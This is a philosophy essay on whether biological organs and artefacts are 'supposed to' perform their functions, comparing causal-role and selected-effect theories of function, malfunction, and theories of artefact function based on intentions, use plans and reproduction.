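# Is Anything in Nature Really "Supposed To" Do Its Job? Functions and Norms in Organisms, Artefacts and Machines

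## What do we claim when we say a heart is supposed to pump blood?

In everyday speech and in biology, a thing's function is what it is for. A kettle is for boiling water, and a heart is for pumping blood. Philosophers call such statements function ascriptions. Biologists make them about genes, proteins, organs and behaviour, and the practice is older than modern biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) quotes the physician William Harvey, who in 1616 named pumping blood through the arteries as the heart's chief function. People also say that a heart is "supposed to" pump blood, and that something is wrong with a heart that cannot. This sounds like talk of norms, or standards that a thing can meet or fall short of, but philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether it is. Some think that function ascriptions state real norms, and others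 that they state ordinary facts that merely resemble norms. Still others think the whole vocabulary is a figure of speech carried over from the things people make.

The heart is the stock example in discussions of function, as noted in the survey *Function and Teleology*. A beating heart pumps blood, makes a throbbing noise and takes up room in the chest, but only the pumping is its function. The noise can be useful too, since doctors listen to it, and a timely diagnosis can save the patient's life. Chen (2024), in *Two dimensions of the biological function debate*, points out that biologists might not call the sentence "the function of the heart is to make a noise" empirically incorrect, but they would find it inadequate and would mostly avoid saying it. So when we say that a part has a function, we claim more than that it has some effect, or even a beneficial one.

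Suppose disease has ruined a heart so that it can no longer pump. A stone can't pump blood either, but nobody thinks anything is wrong with the stone. We call the ruined heart a failing heart, instead of a useless lump of muscle, because pumping is still its function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that a thing can have a function it is unable to perform.

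### What a theory of function has to do

These observations about the heart lie behind three requirements that philosophers usually place on a theory of function. First, saying that a trait has a function should explain something, and on the most common view it should explain why the trait is there. Cars have windscreen wipers, for example, because wipers clear water from windscreens. Second, the theory should distinguish functions from lucky benefits. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not their function. Third, it should allow for malfunction, as when a ruined heart can't pump blood but is still supposed to.

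The etiological theory identifies a thing's function with the effect that historically explains why things of its type exist, and it is meant to meet all three demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these demands as canonical, but neither universally accepted nor strict conditions of adequacy. Failing to account for malfunction therefore does not by itself refute a theory, since its defenders may deny that a theory of function has to do so.

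That decision matters because norms seem to come in when we speak of malfunction. Krohs, in *Function*, observes that biologists who speak of malfunction measure a part against a norm, a kind of assessment that physics gave up at the Renaissance. We say that something has gone wrong with a kidney when it stops filtering blood, but a satellite's orbit is not faulty when it decays.

### Functions without malfunction

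The best-known theory that does without malfunction comes from Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*. Cummins first attacks the idea that scientists ascribe functions to explain why a part is there. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, had tried to set out such explanations as deductions: the organism is working properly, it can do so only if its blood circulates, a heart would circulate the blood, therefore it has a heart. The conclusion does not follow, because something else might circulate the blood, and surgeons have kept patients alive with artificial pumps. We can deduce only that the organism contains something that circulates its blood.

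Cummins denies that natural selection lets us explain a structure's presence by what it does. An organism's structures depend on the genetic plan it inherits, and mutations alter that plan regardless of what the structures do. Selection can eliminate bad plans but cannot create new ones. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small structure that expels excess water from single-celled organisms living in fresh water. Some marine species also have it, although they have the opposite problem of losing water. Cummins argues that the vacuole is presumably there for the same reason in both, so its presence in freshwater organisms cannot be due to what it does there.

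Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, answers that nothing has a single cause. A trait that helped an animal's ancestors survive and breed also helped bring about the present animal, and therefore the present animal's trait. Genes cause the trait too, but that does not cancel the contribution of selection. This seems right, since there seems to be no reason for a causal explanation to stop at the genes. Cummins still disagreed, and in *Neo-teleology* he accused those who explain traits by their functions of trivialising natural selection.

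Even if Cummins was wrong about selection, his own account of functions survives, as Millikan grants. It concerns a different question, which is how a system does what it does. For example, an assembly line can turn out a finished product because each worker or machine can do some simpler task, and because the tasks fit together in the right order. A worker may be able to do many things, but the worker's function on the line is whichever of them we mention when we explain how the line makes its product.

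Stated more exactly, a part *x* of a system *s* has the function of doing φ, relative to an analysis *A* of the system's capacity to do ψ, just in case two conditions hold:

- *x* is capable of doing φ in *s*;
- *A* appropriately and adequately accounts for the capacity of *s* to do ψ, in part by appealing to the capacity of *x* to do φ.

The heart can pump, and its pumping helps to explain how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes, so pumping is its function in that system. Philosophers now call this a causal-role function.

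The definition risks counting noise-making as a function of the heart, because the heart's beat explains the throbbing sound of the circulatory system as a whole. Cummins replies that such an analysis is hardly worth giving. An analysis is worthwhile when the capacities of the parts are much simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it, so that the organisation of the parts explains most of what the whole does. Explaining a noise by smaller noises meets none of these conditions. But Cummins admits that the difference is one of degree, so on this theory the line between functions and mere effects is blurred, and it also depends on what we want to explain.

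The first condition rules out malfunction, because on this account a part that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping. In the encyclopedia's example, a heart that has a hole in its septum (the wall between its two sides) and cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life lacks the function of doing so.

On Cummins's theory, a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping, because functions explain how a system works and this heart does no pumping that could explain anything about the body. Cummins does allow that we sometimes say a device is for preventing accidents although it cannot prevent any, but then we are talking about its designer's intentions. Brains and organisms have no designers whose intentions biologists could consult. Millikan illustrates the consequence with cumulus clouds, which have the causal-role function of making rain in the cycle that refills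 lakes and rivers. Yet a cloud that yields no rain has not malfunctioned, and making rain was never its purpose.

Few doctors would be happy to treat hearts and clouds alike. Some philosophers accept this consequence. Paul Sheldon Davies and Arno Wouters both deny that malfunction matters much to how biologists ascribe functions. Others think the problem arises even in the explanations Cummins meant his definition to cover. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that when physiologists explain how bodies operate, they already rely on a notion of normal or proper function that Cummins's definition does not supply.

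A more recent article, *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, tries to show that causal-role theories can account for malfunction after all. It argues that capacities depend on conditions. A failing heart cannot pump efficiently unaided, but it may be able to with drugs or surgery. So it can have the capacity that the definition requires and still lack the capacity to pump efficiently in normal circumstances. This undermines the quick argument that a causal-role theorist must find malfunction contradictory. But the article leaves open which circumstances are normal, and mentions statistics, evolutionary history and designers' intentions among the candidates for deciding this. The standard that the heart fails to meet then comes from whichever of these we choose, not from the causal-role analysis.

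### What "supposed to" might mean

Suppose we keep the idea of malfunction, and with it the claim that a ruined heart is supposed to pump blood. We could mean at least three things by that claim.

We could be stating a descriptive norm, which is a standard that things can depart from, but that implies no "ought" without a further premise. An average is a norm of this kind. A very tall woman departs from the average height but has done nothing wrong. Millikan uses "normative" in this broad sense, for any measure from which actual departures are possible, and insists that her own notion of function is neither evaluative nor prescriptive. Her notion is not an average either, since ears would still be for hearing if an epidemic deafened most of the population. A deaf ear departs from a standard set by the history of ears, and for Millikan, the claim that the ear is supposed to enable hearing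 is normative only in this sense.

We could instead be evaluating the heart as good or bad of its kind. Burelli (2019), in *Norms from Nature*, starts with the example of a knife and says that once we call cutting its function, we can evaluate knives by how well they cut. A blunt knife is a poor knife, and in the same way a heart that barely pumps would be a poor heart, not merely an unusual one.

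Or we could be stating a prescriptive norm, one that itself entails that something ought to be done or gives someone a reason to do it. "You are supposed to stop at a red light" normally states a norm of this kind. *Functional explanation*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that "there is some sense in which items ought to perform their functions". Whether that claim is prescriptive depends on the sense of "ought".

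These readings are easy to confuse when the example is a heart, because we want hearts to work. They are easier to tell apart with the spike protein of a coronavirus, which binds to a molecule on the surface of a cell and lets the virus in. That is its function, by the same standards that make pumping the function of the heart, and a mutant spike that cannot bind is defective. We might even call it a bad spike. But nobody ought to help the spike bind. Its function doesn't give a researcher designing an antibody to block it even a weak reason to let it bind.

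The "ought" may be real for hearts even if it isn't for viruses, but it seems to come from the patient, who wants to live and whose life matters. Saying that the heart's function is to pump blood would then add only that pumping is what the heart contributes.

This is an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought". The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume warned against deriving statements about what ought to be from statements about what is. "This heart has the function of pumping, and it cannot pump" does not imply that anybody ought to repair it. We need a further premise, for example that we ought to save the patient's life where we can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* applies Hume's warning to functions. If function ascriptions were prescriptive, a theory that built them out of purely descriptive facts would seem to ignore the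 warning. If they are descriptive, such a theory does not derive an "ought" from an "is". Evaluations are harder to classify, because "this is a bad knife" looks less like a plain fact than "this is a blunt knife" does.

### Three claims in conflict

We are now in a position to see why the dispute has lasted. Each of the following claims is attractive taken singly:

(a) Function ascriptions to organisms are literally true.

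(b) Function ascriptions state genuine norms, meaning norms that are prescriptive or evaluative, and more than descriptive.

(c) Genuine norms need a mind behind them, and no mind made the heart.

These claims cannot all be true. If the heart is literally for pumping, and saying so states a genuine norm, then there is a genuine norm for hearts with no mind behind it. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) comes closest to stating the conflict in full, and it presents support for each claim.

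One argument that function ascriptions are literally true is that biologists find them very useful, and the simplest explanation is that organisms really have functions. This is suggestive at best. As Bauer notes, teachers find it useful to picture the atom as a little solar system, even though the picture is false.

The argument for genuine norms is that a thing's function need not be anything it does, is disposed to do, or even could do. The aviation pioneer Samuel Langley built a launching apparatus to give his flying machine its initial lift. It failed, and the laws of physics meant it could not have succeeded, yet providing lift was still its function. Bauer concludes that a function is what a thing ought to do. The example does show that functions set a standard which a thing can completely fail to meet, but not that this standard is more than descriptive. A defender of Millikan can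 accept everything Bauer says about Langley's apparatus without concluding that it ought to have provided lift.

The case for tying norms to minds is that norms seem odd without them. Some lineages of animals die out and others survive, but it is far from obvious that the survivors have met a standard by surviving. Bauer quotes the psychologist William James, who complained in 1890 that Darwinians talk as if survival were "a sort of actual should-be" existing in the physical world. James thought that without an onlooker, an animal's reactions are neither useful nor hurtful and merely have consequences. The second half of (c) has not always seemed obvious either. Plato described living things as the work of a divine craftsman, and anyone who still believes something similar can consistently accept both literal truth and genuine norms. Most philosophers in the present debate do not believe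 this.

That leaves three responses. On the metaphor view, function ascriptions to organisms are not literally true, and we speak of hearts as if someone had designed them. On the descriptive view, the ascriptions are literally true but state only descriptive norms. Realists about natural norms, such as Bauer, hold that the ascriptions are literally true and state genuine norms, and they deny that such norms need a mind.

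This sorting is an aid to reading the literature, and some authors do not fit neatly into one group. Cummins takes function ascriptions literally and rejects genuine norms, which puts him nearest to the descriptive view, but on his theory a ruined heart does not depart even from a descriptive norm of function. Davies shares his doubts about malfunction. Davies also holds, in passages that Bauer quotes, that nothing fixes the functions of natural systems and that our psychology inclines us to see these systems as being for something, which is close to the metaphor view. Millikan is the clearest case of the descriptive view, but she sometimes writes of "biological purpose", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests we should probably take as a metaphor.

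## How can a history of selection fix what a thing is supposed to do?

According to the etiological theory, a history of selection, rather than a mind, sets the standard that a ruined heart fails to meet. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive long enough to breed, and this is part of the reason hearts exist today. Pumping is therefore the function of hearts, including those that can't pump. The idea is simple, but philosophers have needed several attempts to state it correctly, and some deny that it allows for malfunction at all.

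### Wright's formula and the electrified pole

Larry Wright, the first philosopher to defend a developed version of the theory, proposed a two-part formula in the 1970s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out and criticises. The function of X is Z just in case:

- X is there because it does Z;
- Z results from X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their presence. Their noise also results from their presence, but it isn't why they are there. Wright wanted the formula to work for tools as well as organs, and for creationists as well as Darwinians, so he left open how a thing's effect leads to its being there. A creationist could say that God made hearts because he wanted blood to circulate.

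The effects of a trait can explain why an animal has it if those effects occurred in the animal's ancestors. Garson, in *Functions and Populations*, uses the example of zebras, which biologists say have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. A zebra must have stripes before they can deter flies, so the effect of its own stripes can't explain why it has them. The explanation is that earlier zebras' stripes kept flies away, which helped those zebras leave offspring, and the offspring inherited stripes.

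Wright read the "does" in his formula without a tense, so it could refer to what X did, does or will do. Millikan complains that Wright refused to reduce "because X does Z" to a claim about what things like X have done in the past, and that he never explained how what a thing does now could cause it to be there now.

The formula also makes malfunction hard to explain. A ruined heart doesn't pump, so pumping isn't a result of its being there and, by the formula, isn't its function. We could take X to mean hearts in general, which do pump, but then we would need a reason to count the ruined heart as one of them, which the formula doesn't provide.

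Wright's analysis also fails in the opposite direction, by implying functions where there are none. Suppose a man grips a metal pole and a current running through him prevents him from letting go. His hand stays on the pole because his grip lets the current through, and the current runs through him because his hand is on the pole. Both of Wright's conditions hold, so the analysis implies that the function of his grip is to let the current through. Wright conceded the point in 2010 and added that the effect must be a "virtue". For natural selection, he takes a virtue to be an adaptive consequence. This definition is needed if we hope to explain norms by plain facts, because "virtue" on its own would assume an evaluation.

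### Naming selection outright

Karen Neander's definition of 1991, which she framed for physiology, has no need of virtues because it mentions natural selection directly. An item X in an organism O has the proper function of doing something just in case:

- earlier items of X's type did it, and by doing so contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, through their own offspring or those of relatives);
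- this caused natural selection to favour the genotype that gives rise to X.

The man on the pole is no longer a counterexample, because natural selection did not produce his grip by favouring earlier grips that conducted electricity. Both conditions concern what earlier items did, so an item that has never done anything useful can still meet them.

Since the 1970s, critics of accounts that rely on natural selection had objected that Harvey discovered the heart's function without knowing anything about selection. If "function" means what Neander says it means, it is unclear how he could have known what he was talking about. Neander answers that she is describing how biologists ascribe functions, made more precise by their current theory. Millikan answers that her definition is theoretical, like the statement that water is H₂O. People could recognise water for thousands of years without knowing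 its composition, and Harvey could likewise recognise a function without knowing what makes it one.

This seems to me a sufficient answer to the point about Harvey, but a theoretical definition needs a different kind of support. Millikan has to show that a history of selection lies behind the things we ordinarily recognise as functions, much as a chemist can show that the composition of water explains how water behaves. She accepts some surprising results, for instance that the parts of an exact double of you, created by accident a moment ago, would have no functions in her sense.

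Millikan's fullest definition comes from her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*. Christie, Brusse and colleagues (2022), in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions*, consider it the most careful in the literature, although they reject the theory. It applies to members of what Millikan calls a reproductively established family, which is roughly a lineage of items connected by copying. The normal members of the family share some character C. A member *m* then has the function of doing F just in case:

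- some of *m*'s ancestors did F;
- among a range of items that included these ancestors and also things without C, having C went together with doing F, partly because C caused F;
- this connection between C and F helps to explain why *m* exists, either because it led directly to *m*'s reproduction or because it explains why the family spread.

An ear can be deaf from birth because its sensory cells never developed. It still belongs to a lineage, since its owner inherited genes that also built the ears of parents and grandparents. Normal members of that lineage have a structure, C, that turns vibrations into nerve signals. The deaf ear lacks C, but the definition requires only that the lineage has it.

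Some of the deaf ear's ancestors enabled their owners to hear. The right structure enabled animals to hear better than animals without it. Hearing helped those animals to survive and breed, so genes for ears spread, and without this history the deaf ear would not exist. Enabling hearing is therefore its proper function, even though it has never enabled anyone to hear. Millikan gives this example, and her full definition has a clause covering items that are "malformed" in a sense she defines.

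The condition about the connection between C and F is easy to overlook, but without it the theory would count too many effects as functions. Hearts are red, and each generation inherits red hearts from the last. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, use this example against versions of the theory that require only inheritance, since those versions would make being red a function of heart muscle. We need what Buller calls the "strong" theory, which requires that there was selection *for* the trait. Red hearts did not displace paler hearts by being red. Millikan can exclude the stages of the water cycle for the same reason. Rain helps to fill the lakes that later rain comes from, but it has not spread at the expense of some rival that refilled lakes less well.

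Millikan also distinguishes a defective item from one that merely lacks an opportunity. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, usually because they never meet one, not because they are defective. Meeting an egg was among the conditions under which earlier sperm succeeded. Millikan calls such conditions "Normal", capitalised to distinguish them from average conditions. A sperm that never meets an egg fails to perform its function, but it malfunctions only if it could not fertilise an egg under Normal conditions.

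### Flippers, and how far back to look

As stated so far, the theory has the absurd consequence that every penguin is defective. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flying, and penguins would not have flippers otherwise. The theory therefore implies that flippers are supposed to enable flight, which no penguin's flippers do.

In the 1990s Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths independently proposed that only recent selection determines a trait's function. Selection has recently favoured flippers for swimming, so swimming is their function. For Griffiths, how recent the selection must be depends on the trait, because the relevant period is one in which that trait could have been expected to regress if it were useless. Selection can continue after every member of a species has the trait, as long as it keeps weeding out harmful mutations.

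But there may be no harmful mutations to weed out for a while, and then no selection takes place. Peter Schwartz therefore suggested that a trait that selection once favoured keeps its function as long as it stays useful. Millikan finds this sensible, but she also thinks a trait can have a function it hardly ever performs. By her account, a human infant dropped into very cold water stops breathing and goes into a kind of hibernation. Few infants now need this response, but she sees no reason to deny that it has a function.

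Capraru argues in *Teleological functional explanations* that nobody has explained why defenders of the etiological theory are entitled to say that functions can be lost. The flight of distant ancestors is still among the causes of an ostrich's wings. If a function is an effect that explains why a thing exists, those defenders need a reason to stop counting the older causes.

One answer is to distinguish how ostriches came to have wings from why they still have them. We have to mention flight to explain how they came to have wings, but to explain why they still have them, we should look for something the wings have done more recently, such as steadying the bird or attracting mates. Recent-history theories take a trait's function to be what explains why it has persisted. This seems reasonable, but it depends on our choice of what to explain. Once we have made that choice, the facts about selection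 determine what the function is.

Defining function by history also means that a new trait has no function at first. Suppose the first striped zebra was a mutant whose stripes kept flies off. On the etiological theory, its stripes were not yet for keeping flies off. García-Valdecasas and Deacon think this counts against the theory, but we already say that noses hold up glasses by luck and are not for that. The first stripes were also just a lucky benefit, until selection made that benefit part of the reason zebras have stripes.

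### Selection within one lifetime

So far selection has meant natural selection over generations, but it can also happen within a single brain. A young brain forms many more connections between nerve cells than it will keep. The connections compete, and those that tend to fire together with their neighbours survive while others disappear. The connections don't reproduce, but the surviving ones are there because of what they did, and because they did it better than their rivals.

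In 2011 Justin Garson proposed counting differential retention, in which some items last longer than others because of what they do, as a form of selection. On his generalised theory, it can give a thing a function, just as differential reproduction can. A connection in an animal's brain can then have a function that no ancestor's brain ever performed. Learning by trial and error is similar, since an animal keeps the behaviour that brings a reward and drops the rest. In the 1980s, David Papineau and Fred Dretske had included learning in selection theories of function. Dretske described functions that arise when conditioning recruits an internal state for some task.

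Waves erode soft rocks on a beach faster than hard ones, so the hard rocks are still there because they resisted the waves. On the generalised theory, resisting waves might then count as their function. Bourrat (2021) objects that the theory seems to ascribe functions to things that intuitively have none.

Garson responds by requiring a population, meaning a group whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Connections in the brain compete with each other, whereas a rock on the beach does not usually last longer because its neighbour has worn away. The boundary is not sharp, since pebbles do grind against each other. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* raises the harder case of competition between organisms of different species. These organisms affect one another's survival, so whole organisms may acquire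 functions by outlasting their competitors, which few biologists would want to say.

If being sorted by waves were enough to give a rock a function, then a rock could be supposed to resist the sea, and "supposed to" would hardly sound like a norm any more. Garson's population requirement excludes the rocks by limiting which sorting processes count, but it adds nothing to the kind of standard that selection sets.

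### Is a heart that cannot pump still a heart?

The theory's main advantage over Cummins's was supposed to be malfunction. Paul Sheldon Davies argues that this advantage is an illusion. His argument, to which Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction Defended*, replies, turns on how we sort things into types, and we can lay it out as follows:

1. An item has a selected function only if it belongs to the type that selection favoured for doing F.
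2. That type is a functional type, so its members are the items with the capacity that selection favoured, the capacity to do F.
3. A ruined heart has lost the capacity to pump.
4. So a ruined heart does not belong to the type, does not have the function of pumping, and cannot malfunction.

If this is right, the ruined heart doesn't count as a heart in the sense that matters to the theory, so it is once again a useless lump of muscle rather than a bad heart.

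The argument is valid, or nearly so, but its second premise is open to question. Millikan saw the difficulty in 1989, when she asked how members of a category that cannot do its job belong to the same category as those that can. She rejected the answer that they merely look similar. Driftwood can look much like an oar without being one, and no one can say exactly which features a can opener that doesn't work must share with one that does. Her own answer for organs is that they belong together through copying, so a ruined heart is grouped with other hearts because of where it came from, regardless of what it can do now.

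But descent can't be the whole answer, because flippers descend from wings and we don't want to class them together. Sullivan-Bissett accepts that Davies has found a gap in historical theories and that they need adjusting to close it. She proposes two conditions for belonging to a functional kind, one about an item's history and one about its structure, so that an item can meet both and still be unable to perform the function. A heart with a failing muscle descends from hearts that pumped, and it still has its chambers and valves in roughly the right places. It therefore counts as a heart, so it has the function of pumping and can malfunction.

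A heart that has lost one valve clearly has enough of the structure left to count as a heart, and a scrap of tissue in an embryo whose heart never formed probably doesn't. There will be cases in between that nobody can settle. Millikan accepts such cases, which on her theory arise when whatever produced the item partly failed, and she warns against definitions that "cut sharp edges where there are none in nature". I think she is right. A few doubtful cases don't show that no broken heart is a heart, which is what Davies needs to show.

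A related objection is that the theory is circular. If a thing's function makes it a heart, and that function depends on the history of hearts, then we must identify past hearts to find the function, but we need the function to identify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bence Nanay for this objection and describes a 2012 reply by Neander and Alex Rosenberg.

Neander and Rosenberg begin with inheritance, so they can place a trait in its lineage without already knowing its function. They trace a penguin's flipper, for example, back through the penguin's ancestors by following the mechanisms that passed the trait from each generation to the next. The resulting lineage has flippers at the recent end and wings further back. They then divide the lineage wherever selection for some effect started or stopped. There was selection for flying in an early segment but not in the latest,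 where there was selection for swimming. The penguin's flipper is in the latest segment, so its function is to help the penguin swim.

The same procedure answers Davies. We can place a ruined heart in its segment by its ancestry, whether or not it pumps. We need a way to match each of the offspring's organs to its ancestor in the parent, but development can provide one. Capraru suggests that a trait corresponds to its precursor in the previous generation when both have the same developmental explanation, a criterion that doesn't mention function. The boundaries between segments may be blurred, since selection for flying presumably faded over many generations. But a heart that fails is still a heart, and the theory allows for malfunction as long as we don't classify things by what they can do at present.

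### Does the selected effect really explain the trait?

Christie and colleagues argue that a function in this sense often does not explain why a trait exists, contrary to what has been assumed so far. They admit that it does if evolution is simple. Suppose flies prefer to bite plain animals, and this preference never changes. Striped zebras then suffer fewer bites, leave more offspring, and eventually replace plain ones, so deterring flies explains why zebras have stripes.

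Now suppose that the flies evolve too, and specialise in whichever pattern is most common. Stripes then protect zebras only while most of the available animals are plain. If stripes became the common pattern, flies would come to prefer them, and stripes would attract bites. In some versions, stripes become more and less common in turn, and about half the time they harm their bearers. On the theory, stripes still have the function of reducing bites, because they sometimes did so and spread as a result. But the whole interaction between zebras and flies is what explains how common stripes are. Christie and colleagues do not claim that zebra stripes evolved this way, but they argue that the theory would ascribe the same function to stripes whether or not they did.

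Their real example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches have more testosterone and drive black-headed finches away from nesting holes, while black-headed finches put more effort into raising their young. In the wild there are about three black heads to every red one. Biologists explain this with the Hawk-Dove game, a simple model of contests over a resource. Let *V* be the value of a nesting hole, *C* the cost of losing a fight, with *C* greater than *V*, and *p* the proportion of aggressive birds, or Hawks. Two Hawks fight, and each can expect (*V* − *C*)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes everything, and two Doves share. The average payoffs are:

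- for a Hawk, *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*;
- for a Dove, (1 − *p*)*V*/2.

Hawks and Doves do equally well when *p* = *V*/*C*. If Hawks are rarer than that, they do better than Doves and become more common, and if they are more common, they do worse. In this simple model, a population with one Hawk in four is stable if losing a fight reduces fitness by four times as much as gaining the hole increases it.

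The selected effect of high testosterone is to help a finch win nesting holes. Christie and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why a quarter of the finches have high testosterone, or why there are two kinds of finch. In the models they cite, the number of red-headed finches would collapse without the other kind.

Some traits succeed because of how they perform in bad conditions as well as in good ones. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A risky plant's numbers stay the same in a good year and halve in a bad one, while a cautious plant's numbers are multiplied by 0.71 every year. The risky plant has the higher average multiplier, 0.75. But growth compounds, so after one good year and one bad year the risky plant has 0.5 of its original numbers and the cautious plant has about 0.504. Some annual plants are cautious in a similar way. Their seeds germinate in different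 years, so a drought cannot kill them all. An explanation of this trait must include both the droughts and the good years, whereas Millikan's Normal conditions include only those in which the trait succeeded.

The history of any trait contains failures as well as successes, and the etiological theory takes the successes as the standard for what the trait is supposed to do. Its defenders justified this by saying that the successes explain why the trait exists. If the failures are just as much a part of that explanation, it is less clear why the successes should set the standard.

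Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that even in the simplest case, a function never fully explains a trait. We also need to know which alternatives were available, how organisms inherited them, and much else. Helping to win nesting holes is still an indispensable part of the explanation for red-headed finches. Okasha also argues that function ascriptions have an objective basis as long as we can work out the function from the complete history, even if we can't work out the history from the function. Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, reports that Garson and Justine Kingsbury also reply that the theory never aimed to explain completely how common a trait is.

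Christie and colleagues anticipate this reply and think it concedes too much. If relevance to the explanation is enough, they say, then even the noise of the heart will have a function, since doctors with stethoscopes have saved many lives. This doesn't seem to follow, because noisy hearts did not spread by outcompeting silent ones. Millikan's condition that selection must have favoured the trait over actual alternatives still excludes the noise, even if we drop the demand for a full explanation.

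Dewey agrees that the theory doesn't have to explain everything about a trait, but still asks why we should single out the good effects when the bad ones explain just as much. Kingsbury answers that the theory concerns only what stripes did when they contributed to fitness. That is true, but it restates the choice without defending it. Neander answers better, by pointing out that bodies can go wrong in countless ways and work properly in only a few. Physiologists can't describe every possible failure, so they describe the normal system and treat failures as departures from it.

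Dewey objects that this works only if selection has been uniform enough to produce a single design. The finches suggest otherwise, because a physiologist would only have to describe two kinds of finch instead of one. Neander's answer gives biologists a good scientific reason to use successes as the standard when they describe hearts, but it does not yet show that there is a reason for hearts to pump.

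Okasha's reply works less well where the trait that selection favours keeps changing. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three kinds. Orange-throated males are very aggressive and defend large territories, blue-throated males defend smaller ones, and yellow-throated males look like females and sneak into the territories of others. Orange beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange, as in rock, paper, scissors, so the numbers of each kind rise and fall in a cycle. At any moment most males are following a strategy that is not the best available. Okasha thinks the strategies therefore have no functions, but on the etiological theory they do, because each has had periods of success. If a trait had to be useful now to have a function, the strategies would keep gaining and losing functions as the cycle continued.

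Okasha is not obviously right about the lizards. A yellow male's resemblance to a female seems to be for getting past other males, even in years when the tactic is doing badly. Still, the example shows that a history of selection can leave it unclear whether a trait has a function at all. It can also be unclear whether there has been enough selection to give a trait a function. Kingsbury argues that any degree of selection is enough, whereas Millikan thinks nothing is gained by setting a minimum.

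These doubts do not apply to the deaf ear or the ruined heart. In such cases, facts about ancestors fix what counts as success, and the organ falls short of it whether or not anybody minds. This is the kind of standard the descriptive view needed, one that no mind has to set. Capraru and Millikan both call it a norm but deny that it prescribes anything. The history of ears and hearts does not establish whether such a standard is a genuine norm.

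## Is a faulty artefact breaking a real norm?

If any faulty thing breaks a real norm, a faulty kettle probably does, because somebody meant it to boil water, whereas nobody meant the heart to pump blood. But philosophers disagree about whose purposes give an artefact its function, and some doubt that anyone's purposes do. It is also unclear what we mean when we say that the kettle ought to boil water.

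If someone had never driven a nail with their hammer but had used it for ten years to hold a door open, most of us would say that the hammer is still for driving nails and that its owner merely uses it as a doorstop, even if it holds the door well. A theory of artefact function should either explain this difference or give us a reason to reject it.

### Makers, users and plans

The simplest theory is that an artefact is for whatever its maker intended. Neander defines the functions of organs by natural selection, but she thinks artefacts need no such history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artefacts, her view is that designers only have to choose a thing believing or hoping that it will do what they want. A hammer is for driving nails because its maker chose a hard head and a long handle for that purpose.

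On the encyclopedia's reading, however, users can give things functions in the same way. Someone who pounds in a nail with the heel of a shoe immediately gives the shoe that function. If so, the hammer acquired the function of holding the door on its first day in the house, and this function has the same standing as driving nails. If the owner polishes the floor and the hammer starts to slide, we would have to call it a malfunctioning doorstop, which seems wrong. We could count only the maker's intentions, but then we need to explain why they should outrank the owner's.

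Artefacts may also have functions that nobody intended. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, gives the example of a totem pole that strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, although no one in the tribe made it or uses it for that. A defender of the intention theory could call this a lucky benefit. Artiga replies that anthropologists and sociologists need to recognise such functions, since otherwise they would stop investigating an object once they found it had no intended use.

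Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas look at what people do with artefacts. In *Developing Plans of Use* (Vermaas and Houkes 2003), they say that designing starts with users' goals. Designers then work out a plan, which is a series of actions that lets users reach those goals, typically by handling some object. The plan for a hammer is roughly to grip the end of the handle, swing, and let the head strike the nail. The hammer's function is the capacity that this plan relies on.

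The theory also requires that the object's physical make-up justify the belief that the plan will work, and that designers communicate the plan to users, who may pass it on to others. Hammering nails easily meets both requirements. The owner's plan for the door is also justified, since the hammer is heavy and the door is light, but the owner thought of it and has told no one. If we apply the theory strictly, holding the door is therefore not yet a function of the hammer. It might become one if the neighbours took up the idea.

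This explains the difference between what the hammer is for and what its owner does with it. It also means that we evaluate the plan for using the hammer. The chapter *Use plans* explains that Houkes and Vermaas judge plans by standards of practical rationality, particularly effectiveness and efficiency. The doorstop plan may be excellent by those standards. But people make and carry out plans, so a bad plan is their failing, not the hammer's.

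### Copies and prototypes

Beth Preston gives intentions a much smaller role. On her theory, an artefact's proper function depends on why people have kept reproducing things of its kind. People kept making hammers because earlier ones drove nails, so this hammer is supposed to drive nails. Preston also recognises causal-role functions, which she calls system functions. If a household uses the hammer to keep the door open, doing so is one of its system functions, but the hammer can malfunction only by being unable to drive nails.

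On this theory, as we wanted, ten years as a doorstop don't change the hammer's proper function, because what it has done since it was made doesn't explain why it exists. But if manufacturers began to make more hammers because people were buying them as doorstops, later hammers could acquire the proper function of holding doors.

Preston accepts that people have intentions when they make and use things, but she argues that a culture reproduces these intentions along with the artefacts. For example, people form the intention to put a plate under a flowerpot only where there are both plates and potted plants. She also doesn't think we can simply apply the theory of natural selection to artefacts. She argues in the abstract of *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* that biological fitness has no cultural analogue, and that we should instead study how people reproduce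 and use things.

Theories based on reproduction have trouble with inventions. Artiga imagines Gideon Sundback, the inventor of the zipper, with an early prototype that does not work. The prototype seems to be for joining two edges of cloth, which is why Sundback is disappointed when it fails. But on Preston's theory it has no proper function, because it has no ancestors, and no causal-role function of joining cloth, because it can't do so. The theory implies that the prototype is just cloth with bits of metal attached, not a failed zipper.

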